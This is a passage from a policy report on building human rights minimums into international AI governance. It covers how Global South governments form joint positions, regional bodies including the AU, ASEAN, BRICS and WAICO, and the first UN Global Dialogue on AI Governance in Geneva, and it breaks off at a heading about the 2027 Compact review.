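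The bus station example shows the limits of translating law into technical requirements. Engineers can measure false matches, compare them between groups and report them, but they can't derive from the law a single error rate at which the cameras become proportionate. Proportionality also depends on the aim, the alternatives and the safeguards, so somebody with public authority has to set the threshold and give reasons for it. Human rights impact assessments, which come later in the process, can supply the evidence for that decision.

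#### "Human rights fit catastrophic risks poorly"

Human rights cases usually begin with an identifiable victim and a harm that has already happened. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon has no victim yet, and a remedy would be of little use after a catastrophe.

The right to life includes prevention. The UN committee that monitors the civil covenant interprets it as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 2004 for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because the authorities had known of the danger and failed to act. By the same reasoning, a government that has credible warnings about a dangerous model can't just wait. But the law gives little guidance on how to treat a risk that experts put anywhere between negligible and 10%, or on which capabilities should stop a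 release. The Council of Europe convention is particularly weak here because it excludes defence and most research before release, which include much of the work where such dangers could arise.

APC argues in its letter that concern about extreme risks should reinforce attention to the harms people already suffer, not displace it. This is sensible as politics, but capability thresholds and pre-release tests still have to come from safety frameworks written for that purpose, which a rights minimum can only complement. The rights minimum would still apply to the precautions themselves. If a government wanted to read every conversation with a powerful model to catch one would-be poisoner, it would have to show that a clear law allowed this, that the need was real and that no less intrusive method would work, just as the police would at the bus station.

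## Forming a joint position among Global South countries

Most governments in the Global South are too small to get minimum rights protections into an international text alone. Together they can share the drafting and combine their votes, but first they need a position each can defend at home. Preparing one involves collecting evidence of local harm, ranking the problems, finding allies and deciding what to trade.

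### Collecting evidence of harm

A delegation that can name an AI system, a place and the number of people harmed has something to negotiate about, whereas a general statement that AI threatens its society will probably get only a sentence in the preamble.

For Africa, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, have collected much of the material. The 25 researchers and practitioners sort risks in the same way as the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment published in January 2025:

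- Malicious use includes surveillance, fraud and election interference. The paper also puts outside influence here, including dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies. Ugandan police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about how a government with a poor human rights record would use it. In Ghana, criminals have used deepfakes of relatives to steal mobile money.
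- Malfunction includes credit scoring that ignores informal income and diagnostic tools that stop working in a power cut.
- Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre jobs, data centres' demand for scarce water, and electronic waste.

The paper's evidence is uneven. One of its surveillance examples, a Nigerian request for access to Twitter so that officials could delete posts, did not involve AI, and several others rest on single news reports. Its most useful figures come from the Global Index on Responsible AI. Only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and only Kenya showed activity in all three of government policy, government action and work outside government. The index stopped collecting data in November 2023, so a delegation should update the figures before using them.

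In Latin America, language and land feature more prominently. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written by Sequera Buzarquis for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, reports that language models do worse in Spanish and Portuguese than in English and are almost useless in more than 400 Indigenous languages, which affects access to health care, schools and courts. The leading models now handle Spanish nearly as well as English, so the argument is stronger for Indigenous languages. TEDIC wants developers to get a community's free, prior and informed consent before they train models on its language, a standard that Indigenous peoples already invoke against mines and dams. On the environment, negotiators can cite a 2024 ruling by an environmental tribunal in Santiago, which told the Chilean authorities to reconsider Google's permit for a data centre because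 they had not taken account of how climate change would affect the local aquifer.

Much of the Asian evidence comes from data work and elections. Companies in India and the Philippines employ many people to label training data, as do companies in Kenya. One contractor in Kenya paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, a politician circulated a deepfake of Suharto, the country's long-dead dictator, urging people to vote. In Pakistan the same year, Imran Khan's party cloned his voice so that he could address voters from prison. A general ban on political deepfakes would have stopped both, so a delegation that wants one should decide in advance whether it should apply to prisoners who use cloned voices to reach voters.

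### Ranking problems and drafting a text

Countries with a list of fifteen grievances need to choose priorities to form a negotiating position. Negotiators can rank harms by severity, as companies should under the UN Guiding Principles, but they also need to ask whether an AI agreement is the best place to deal with each one. Electronic waste harms many people in Accra, for example, but the Basel Convention and Africa's Bamako Convention already restrict trade in hazardous waste. A delegation would lose little by pursuing waste under those conventions and saving its effort in AI talks for problems that no treaty covers, such as language failures in medical software.

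Segun and colleagues propose five actions: a human rights approach to AI safety, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation with tests in at least 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. Their human rights approach would require strong laws, accountability, and a say for affected communities in how developers design AI and how governments use it. They do not rank the proposals or estimate their costs. The early-warning system also conflicts with the human rights approach, because it would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time for "incendiary narratives". They point out that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and such leaders could use the system to suppress it. A joint text that includes the system should therefore also include the proportionality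 test.

Once a group has chosen its priorities, it can write each one at three levels. Suppose several African and Andean health ministries are worried about software that gives patients bad advice in local languages:

- Opening text: before signing a contract, the supplier must publish error rates for every official language of the buying country.
- Fallback: the supplier must do this for languages that at least 5% of the population speak, and within a year for the rest.
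- Floor: the buyer may run its own tests and cancel the contract if the results are poor.

In return, the ministries could offer to accept a foreign certificate on security while still insisting on local tests for language, since how well a developer protects its model from theft doesn't depend on where the customer is. They would give up little, and the supplier would save money. Dropping the right to complain in exchange for a promise of training places or cheap computing would be a much worse trade, because citizens would lose that right while the government received the benefit.

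Allies will differ from one issue to the next. Kenya, India and the Philippines share an interest in data workers, and Chile and South Africa share one in water. European governments may well support publishing error rates while resisting demands for money. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes administrations from Nairobi to Jakarta testing AI for similar purposes, such as public services, so they have results to compare before they meet anyone else.

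### What the regional bodies have produced

By late 2026, five bodies had produced texts that a negotiator could build on. None of these texts gives individuals a right to complain.

| Body | Main text on AI | Legal force | Treatment of human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (AU) | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Policy | A guiding principle, with binding African treaties behind it |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024), extended to generative AI in 2025 | Voluntary | Mostly through fairness, privacy and "human-centricity" |
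| Latin American and Caribbean ministers | Santiago (2023) and Montevideo (2024) declarations | Political declarations | Explicit, following the UNESCO recommendation |
| BRICS | Leaders' statement on AI governance (2025) | Political statement | Slight beside sovereignty and the right to development |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Founding agreement (2026) | Treaty | Mainly indirect, through the UN Charter |

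The eleventh of the AU strategy's 15 areas of policy action calls for technical standards on safety, new regulation, an annual safety conference, and experts to study AI's effect on peace and security, according to Segun and colleagues. The AU has since appointed the experts. Segun and colleagues welcome the strategy but find it lacking in technical measures. The strategy also depends on governments to turn it into law, and it leaves gaps where rights are most at risk. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa* notes that the AU has no specific rules on AI surveillance during armed conflict.

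ASEAN wrote its guide mainly for companies, which may adapt it to local conditions. The guide recommends risk assessment and human oversight but bans nothing. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network, which could give the group evidence that a voluntary guide does not produce.

The Latin American declarations have the clearest human rights wording of the five, and the region's human rights court gives it some weight. But ministers signed the declarations as statements of intent. TEDIC hopes campaigners can use the results of the third ministerial summit to bring court cases.

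BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India, Russia, South Africa and several newer members, has trouble agreeing on anything specific. King (2026), in *BRICS*, calls it a modest success that the September 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a declaration every member could sign, since some members were on opposite sides of a war. The article's title also contains the charge of "zero accountability" against the group. For AI, BRICS is probably most useful for general demands such as access to technology and a central role for the UN.

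#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the newest of the five and the only permanent organisation created specifically for AI. Eight more countries have joined the 29 founders, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO will concentrate on building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system.

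*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes the organisation as "people-centered" and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC's account adds respect for national sovereignty and civilisational diversity. Neither account mentions human rights, but promoting respect for them is one of the Charter's purposes, so a member that wanted to raise the subject in the Council would have a legal basis for doing so. Civil society would find this harder, since SESEC reports that the Council may admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers but lists no similar arrangement for anyone else.

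Experts interviewed in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) disagree about how much WAICO will matter for rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, expects it to normalise China's state-centred approach as it trains officials and sets standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that norms are more likely to spread through Chinese models and equipment than through documents. She adds that WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

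The organisation's membership already affects other joint positions. According to SESEC's list, WAICO includes 13 of the AU's 55 members, seven of ASEAN's eleven, and seven BRICS members, though not India, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates. Blablová suggests that WAICO may give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. If so, the AU and ASEAN will find it harder to agree on positions that China opposes.

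### Where governments disagree

#### Access first or safeguards first

In Shanghai in July 2026, former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities of AI. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports similar warnings from other delegates that rules could stifle AI in poorer economies. They have a point, because a small company in Ulaanbaatar can't afford the kind of compliance department that a large company in California has.

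Access to AI is hard to separate from safeguards in practice. *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (申, 2026), a Chinese article on what Global South countries need from AI governance, puts development first. It recommends building up local data, skilled staff, competent public agencies and a voice in rule-making. Its main example is farming. If developers train a system mostly on data from large farms, it may give poor advice to smallholders with different crops and soils, and so widen the gap between large and small farms. Testing for that failure would be a safeguard, and without it the technology wouldn't deliver the intended development either.

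Waiting to regulate also has a drawback. Once a welfare ministry has moved its records and staff to one supplier's system, changing supplier becomes expensive and the ministry loses much of its power to demand improvements. A government that wants to regulate later should at least keep its contracts short and its data portable.

Governments and civil society in the same country often disagree about whether AI trials or laws should come first. During a hearing in Paraguay's Congress, the technology ministry recommended trying regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, before passing any AI law. Sequera Buzarquis objects that sandboxes turn the public into test subjects without clear protection if something goes wrong. The article cites Lucía Camacho, who studied sandboxes in Latin America and Europe and found little in them about human rights beyond general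 references. Camacho doesn't reject sandboxes but wants citizens to help design them. A joint position could accept sandboxes on condition that participants consent, that trials have an end date, and that companies compensate anyone they harm.

#### State sovereignty or individual rights

Many disputes about sovereignty arise because the word has two meanings. Segun and colleagues use it for a country's control over its own infrastructure, which they connect to colonial history and to current dependence on foreign companies. They cite a 2020 report that hackers, suspected to be Chinese, had stolen camera footage from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, an allegation China denied. Caster uses "cyber sovereignty" for a state's claim to govern the internet without interference from human rights law.

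A government can demand to host its country's health records and inspect the software that handles them, and still let its citizens sue it for misusing the records. Whether an agreement preserves that accountability often depends on a few words. A clause that protects privacy "in accordance with national law" lets a government legislate the protection away, while "in accordance with national and international law" does not.

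#### China, the European Union or the United States

China, the EU and the United States each offer something. China announced 5,000 AI training places for the Global South over five years, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. That averages fewer than ten places a year for each of more than 130 developing countries. Its free downloadable models may matter more. The EU offers a large market and ready-made legislation, and Pollicy (2025) considers it still the main standard-setter for African digital regulation. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) treats a September 2026 statement by the Group of 20's innovation ministers as the beginnings of a US answer to WAICO. China's representatives also agreed to the statement, so it is weak evidence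 of a rival bloc.

Countries can choose different partners for different purposes. Kenya joined WAICO and is also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the United States, Britain and the EU. India stayed out of WAICO shortly before hosting BRICS, a decision that *The geopolitics of AI* (The Week, 2026) says could reduce its influence. *Global South Representation Won't Fix the World Order Without Power Redistribution* (Garcia, 2026) argues that the Global South needs such "multi-alignment" rather than a new division into two camps. Multi-alignment is easier for Kenya or India than for a country that gets its loans, network equipment and AI from the same place.

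#### Who speaks for the country

A government's position may leave out much of what its citizens want. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, which that forum and the Global South Alliance published in July 2026, calls for an end to the "extractivism" they see in AI's use of labour, land and minerals. It also demands accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, publicly owned computing power, and heavier duties for richer countries. Governments will readily support the last two, but they tend to be less keen on labour and land rules that would also bind them.

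Sequera Buzarquis reports that organisers shut civil society out of the negotiations at the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, even though the Indian hosts often invoked the Global South. The coalition that TEDIC belongs to proposes regional meetings with real power over the agenda, testimony in local languages, and confidential channels for groups that risk punishment at home. A delegation can do some of this with few resources by publishing its draft position a month before the talks.

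### Bargaining power

Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* observes that influence over regulation tends to follow market size, control of infrastructure and dominance of an industry. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, but its economy is only roughly the size of France's, and its governments regulate separately. A developer that dislikes one small country's rules can choose not to sell there. India, Brazil and Indonesia each have more influence, and a regional market with one set of rules would have more than its members do separately.

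Public procurement is probably the most practical source of bargaining power, because it needs no treaty. If fifteen health ministries put the same clause on language testing into their contracts, a supplier would have to meet it to sell to any of them, and the clause would take effect with the next purchase. Companies and donors often provide systems free at first, so the clause should cover gifts and pilot projects too.

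Data gives a country some leverage when foreigners can't get it elsewhere. Developers can copy public web pages without asking, but they need permission for hospital records or recordings of a rarely written language. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a health agreement with the United States after a consumer group sued. The case illustrates the value of such data and the risk that a government will trade it away without asking the people it describes.

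Minerals are a limited source of bargaining power. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 and attracted smelters, but Chinese companies own most of them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda together mine more than half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in many electronic components, but their relations have been hostile for years. China has had more success with export controls on rare earths because it dominates both mining and refining.

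In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, developing countries have a lot of formal power, because their caucus, the Group of 77, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the Assembly. African governments led a campaign to move negotiations on international tax from the OECD to the UN, and won the decisive vote in 2023 by 125 to 48, with most rich countries opposed. The United States then walked out of the talks in 2025. A majority can therefore start a negotiation and shape its agenda, but it can't make the United States, which has the largest AI companies, accept the result.

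### Could the African Union become a rule-maker?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford divides digital power among a company-led American model, a state-led Chinese model and a regulation-led European model. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues that this division makes the rest of the world look like a recipient. The African Union's strategy could give it a different kind of influence by setting out shared priorities and coordinating positions before international negotiations reach their final stages.

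There is some evidence of this. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research centre, wrote its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* for the UN's Global Dialogue and organised the argument around the AU's four categories of risk rather than the EU's. The tax vote shows that African governments can stay united through a long campaign against rich countries. They also have laws to build on. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws.

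The evidence on the other side is stronger. A report by the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi and France's development agency, described by iAfrica (2026), found that Africa's capacity to regulate had grown considerably, but that it had not gained meaningful influence over global AI rules. The report proposed a regulatory dialogue between the AU and the EU and a $200 million fund for African AI governance. When the AU named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI, Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questioned whether AU institutions could turn his leadership into binding policy. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) notes that AU documents reject imported ethics but also acknowledge that three-quarters of young Africans lack digital skills.

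The AU is unlikely to become a rule-maker in the way the EU is, because it can't fine a company or close a market of comparable value. But it could influence definitions and agendas at the UN. Binding rules are also possible within Africa. In 2024 African leaders adopted a protocol on digital trade under the continent's free trade agreement. If governments ratify it and add common requirements for AI, companies would have one large African market to consider. Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, prefer an alliance with Europe, which would bring expertise and a richer market. Unless the AU writes its own text first, the alliance would probably start from the EU's.

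### Replacing one small group with another

WAICO gives many countries a seat that the G7 never offered them. Asia Times thinks an invitation to help write the rules is worth accepting even when it comes from Beijing and reflects China's interests, but warns that WAICO could become another venue in which a rising power sets the terms. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and has far more AI capacity than any other member. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees the adoption of those standards as part of Beijing's aim, since Chinese diplomacy is moving from infrastructure towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance.

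A few countries can dominate a joint position even without China. In the African Union, Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya have most of the specialists, so Malawi or Togo could easily end up approving a draft written in Nairobi. Sundaram and Malek (2026), in *Should BRICS+ Lead the Global South?*, doubt that BRICS has the right purpose or members to speak for developing countries, and would rather revive the Non-Aligned Movement, which formed during the Cold War and has about 120 members. Reviving it would spread power more widely, but a larger group would agree more slowly and on less.

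Before joining a group, a small state can check who pays for the secretariat, whether ordinary members can put items on the agenda, how the group makes decisions, and whether a member that votes against the largest power keeps its training places and computing access. If the founding documents don't answer these questions, the state can seek answers before it signs, when it has the most leverage.

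## Taking part in UN forums and AI summits

Countries that have agreed on a joint position need somewhere to present it. The UN now has two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments also meet at AI summits outside these two bodies. None of these can make binding rules, but negotiators elsewhere may later copy the texts they produce, so a small delegation needs to know who writes each text and when.

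### How the UN process works

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which states promised to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the details for both. It passed by consensus on 26 August 2025 and covers only civilian AI. The Dialogue's seven subjects include the interoperability of governance approaches and the protection of human rights, so a delegation can raise either without being ruled out of order.

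The Dialogue follows a yearly cycle:

1. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
2. The co-chairs consult governments and others, and choose the main topics.
3. The Scientific Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days.
4. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups speak in plenary and thematic sessions.
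5. The co-chairs write a summary.

Governments don't negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight, according to *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups. But this also means no government can veto a sentence, so the co-chairs can record a proposal that a large power dislikes. A delegation will probably have most influence at the second step, before the co-chairs settle the topics. For organisations that can't travel, Global Partners Digital recommends written submissions, regional consultations and direct contact with their own government's UN mission.

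#### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended a list for the General Assembly's approval. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

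The resolution calls for geographical and gender balance but sets no quota for any region. The nationality limit does not account for where members live, so a Nigerian scientist who has worked in California for twenty years still counts as Nigerian. Company employees may serve if they disclose their interests. Judging the Panel's balance therefore requires checking where its members work and who pays them, as well as their nationalities.

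The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they synthesise existing research. If nobody has studied how a medical chatbot performs in Wolof, the Panel will have no findings to include, and readers may assume there is no problem. Universities and health ministries can help by publishing their results before the Panel starts drafting. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing its own safety report in time for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

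### The first Dialogue: Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue after consulting for several months. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

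Some of this input may have changed the agenda. In the spring, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that the organisers expected human rights to run through all the sessions, while some stakeholders also wanted a separate theme for them. One of the four themes did end up covering human rights, along with transparency, accountability and human oversight. The other three were AI's opportunities and wider effects, gaps in access and capacity, and safe and trustworthy AI, which included interoperability. This put human rights and interoperability in different sessions, although a human rights minimum for compatible rules belongs in both.

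Estimates of attendance range from some 2,200 participants, according to Global Network Initiative, to more than 4,200, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives around 4,000. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Some of these attendance figures may include registrations or people who came for other meetings that week. The number of countries is more informative because it means about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

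#### What the co-chairs concluded

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks and build capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
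- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so cooperation is needed to "advance inclusive and interoperable approaches" and make existing initiatives more coherent.

The third point's wording on human rights is weak. A developer could consider the rights of loan applicants, decide that fixing a biased model costs too much, and release it anyway. The point also doesn't mention international law or specify who must consider human rights. The fourth point doesn't specify whether tests, definitions or whole laws should be interoperable, and it isn't linked to the third.

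In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to acknowledge that human rights law already applies to the design, sale and use of AI, call for more human rights due diligence, and list uses that governments should ban or suspend. The four points include none of these requests. The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

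#### What governments said about rights

The national statements help explain the cautious wording. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' caucus. The statements of Türkiye, Japan and the China-led group of friends on capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law.

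Japan and Uruguay show that the disagreement isn't simply between rich and poor countries. According to Schoemaker, Uruguay's representative also spoke for the Group of 77 in July. So Uruguay included human rights when it spoke for itself but left them out when it spoke for more than 130 governments. Delegations that care about rights should expect any large caucus to leave them out too, and should agree on minimum wording before they endorse a joint statement.

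EJIL: Talk! presents access to technology as the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, because it diverts attention from who profits and from whether AI works in development projects at all. Attaching conditions to funding could reconcile these views. For example, the UN's proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI could require any ministry that receives computing power for a welfare system to let claimants contest its decisions. Recipients should help draft such a condition, because they may resent one written only by donors.

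A speaker in a United Nations transcript proposed "minimum practical compatibility" in areas such as terminology, testing and incident reporting, with each country phasing in the requirements as its institutions allow. The speaker pointed out that 5G networks reach 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but only 12% in Africa, so rules that assume good connections everywhere would increase inequality. Phasing in technical duties is sensible, but a government shouldn't be able to postpone equal treatment because of poor connectivity. The speaker's list includes data protection but not discrimination or remedies.

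#### The near-absence of the United States

The United States did not block resolution 79/325. However, it did not attend the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Microsoft and Meta did take part in the launch. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that two weeks before the Geneva meeting, a senior State Department official urged countries to work through partnerships among free-market economies instead.

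One Commerce Department official at assistant-secretary level represented the United States in Geneva, according to a Christian Science Monitor report summarised by 留白 (2026) in *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”* for the Chinese outlet Guancha. A White House official spoke at a different meeting the next day. China sent senior officials, and Chinese companies exhibited robots and office software.

Aneja and Gupta think the absence of the United States may leave more room for countries that usually go unheard, but they doubt that cooperation can work without a state whose policies shape so many others. Both points seem right. Other governments can agree on wording more easily if the United States isn't objecting, but most of the companies they want to influence are American. A delegation should therefore also approach the companies directly, through procurement and the forums they attend.

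### What civil society found lacking

Many people had trouble getting to Geneva. The five coalitions asked the UN to help participants obtain visas, especially those from the Global South. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had warned a year earlier that meetings in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers. eTrade for all reported a similar complaint from Linda Bonyo, who heads the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, about the concentration of AI talks in Geneva. Bonyo also told the Christian Science Monitor that organisers used to hold online meetings in the East African afternoon to suit Americans, and now hold them in the morning to suit China. Both times are convenient in Nairobi, but organisers choose between them according to a large power's schedule.

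Those who did attend found it hard to speak. The coalitions wanted organisers to confirm speakers properly and give two weeks' notice of panel changes. They also found that too few women and Indigenous people took part, that human rights were covered unevenly across the themes, and that civil society had few chances to engage directly with governments. The Association for Progressive Communications did give a keynote address (APC, 2026) during the high-level governmental segment, so civil society was not excluded altogether. A count of speakers by sex, region and sector would let outsiders check how far the complaints are justified.

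The day after the Dialogue, civil society groups, academics and UN bodies held their own meeting at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Of the 180 people who came, 70 were from civil society and only 19 from governments. Global Network Initiative reports that the discussion groups largely agreed that UN processes give people places to exchange views, but that it is unclear how anyone's input affects the outcome.

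Aneja and Gupta consider it a more basic problem that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms before the Dialogue existed, and another discussion of them would not create obligations. They also found that speakers seldom named the companies or governments responsible. They propose separating questions that need more debate from harms that are already well documented, and using the documented harms to set expectations on disclosure, accountability and banned uses.

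### The case for a forum without binding powers

Supporters of the Dialogue mostly appeal to its legitimacy. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage is its ability to include every country on formally equal terms, unlike the G7 or the AI summits. The article also acknowledges a drawback, which is that a text every government can accept may contain very little.

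A stronger mandate might also have failed. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the 2027 review of the Compact. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations on "common understandings". The final version passed without a vote, but nobody can know whether the draft would have passed.

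Forums without binding powers sometimes change what governments do. Schoemaker cites the Universal Periodic Review, the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of national economies, and the Open Government Partnership, which independently assesses its members' promises. The IMF is a slightly weaker example because it also lends money. All three require governments to report on something specific, which the Dialogue doesn't do. A few states could start doing this voluntarily, for example by reporting each year on how their police or welfare agencies use AI and taking questions from the others.

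Climate policy is another precedent. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Scientific reports and repeated meetings can therefore lead to a treaty, although global emissions kept rising for decades after the convention.

### The India AI Impact Summit

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. In February 2026 India hosted the first summit held in a developing country. The host government largely decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The summits' official titles have changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

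Unlike the Geneva meeting, the New Delhi summit attracted the presidents of France and Brazil and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also a large trade fair. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. The declaration concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, and safety was one theme among several. Its initiatives were voluntary, and it created no enforceable duties on safety or human rights. Leading developers made a separate, unenforceable promise to strengthen the evaluation of their models in more languages. This offers countries whose languages the models handle badly something more specific than any of the four points from Geneva.

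Civil society did worse in New Delhi, where the organisers kept it out of the negotiations, as Sequera Buzarquis reported. MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance, held discussions during the summit and built on them in Geneva, according to Global Network Initiative. A delegation with the resources to prepare for both kinds of meeting might use the summits to get promises from companies, and the UN to get wording that every government has had a chance to discuss.

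### The paradox of participation

Even a well-run forum may change nothing for the people it includes. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisers include more people but the harm to them continues. This happens when organisers treat inclusion as a matter of numbers and procedure, and leave the same people in control of money, agendas and decisions.

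Suppose a woman in Nairobi who labels violent videos for an AI developer gets a visa, a plane ticket and three minutes to speak in a UN plenary. The co-chairs mention data workers in their summary, and the developer puts a photograph of the session in its annual report. Her pay and working conditions stay the same, and she has no influence over the contract, the developer's budget or the next agenda. By the usual measures her participation is still a success, because a worker from the Global South spoke and the record reflects it.

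Png draws on research that found little evidence that participation improves conditions for the most vulnerable people in the long run. This doesn't prove that it never does, and Png also rejects the idea that the Global South has had little effect on international norms. African and Asian governments, for example, helped shape the convention against racial discrimination. But those governments could vote and draft the text, which a guest speaker can't do. One test of whether participation was meaningful is whether the outcome would have been different without it.

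### Conditions for meaningful participation

The complaints from Geneva suggest five conditions that organisers could meet without changing the UN's legal powers.

| Condition | Position at the first Dialogue | What organisers could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Months of consultation, but complaints about late changes | Publish draft text early enough for ministries to consult at home |
| Funding | Travel support from voluntary donations | Reserve paid places for the poorest countries and affected groups |
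| Translation | Six official UN languages | Translate drafts before the deadline for comments, and accept submissions in other languages |
| Reasons | No duty to explain what happened to a proposal | List the main proposals and say why each one failed |
| Regional meetings | Consultations that feed into one central event | Hold regular meetings that can put items on the agenda |

Lack of funding is the easiest barrier to fix. If a trip to New York costs $5,000, bringing one official and one civil society delegate from each of 40 poor countries would cost $400,000, a very small donation for a large AI company or a rich government. Resolution 79/325 encourages such donations and requires the UN to make them public. Donors shouldn't choose the delegates, because an AI developer could then pick only people friendly to it.

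Participation would probably improve most if the co-chairs explained why proposals were accepted or rejected. American federal agencies have to respond to significant comments on a draft regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they don't. The co-chairs couldn't answer every submission separately, but they could group similar proposals and write a paragraph on each group. If a health ministry learned that its clause on language testing had failed because two governments objected to the cost, it could return with a cheaper version.

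Aneja and Gupta want regional processes to be permanent, with a mandate and enough money to shape the Dialogue's priorities over time. Another proposal, discussed at the meeting after the Dialogue, would create hundreds of local assemblies on AI and link them to the UN through formal "docking points". Both proposals could bring in people who will never get to Geneva. But organisers could also use regional meetings to keep poorer countries busy while the real negotiations go on elsewhere, so each meeting should be able to put at least one item on the central agenda.

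### New York in May 2027 and the Compact review

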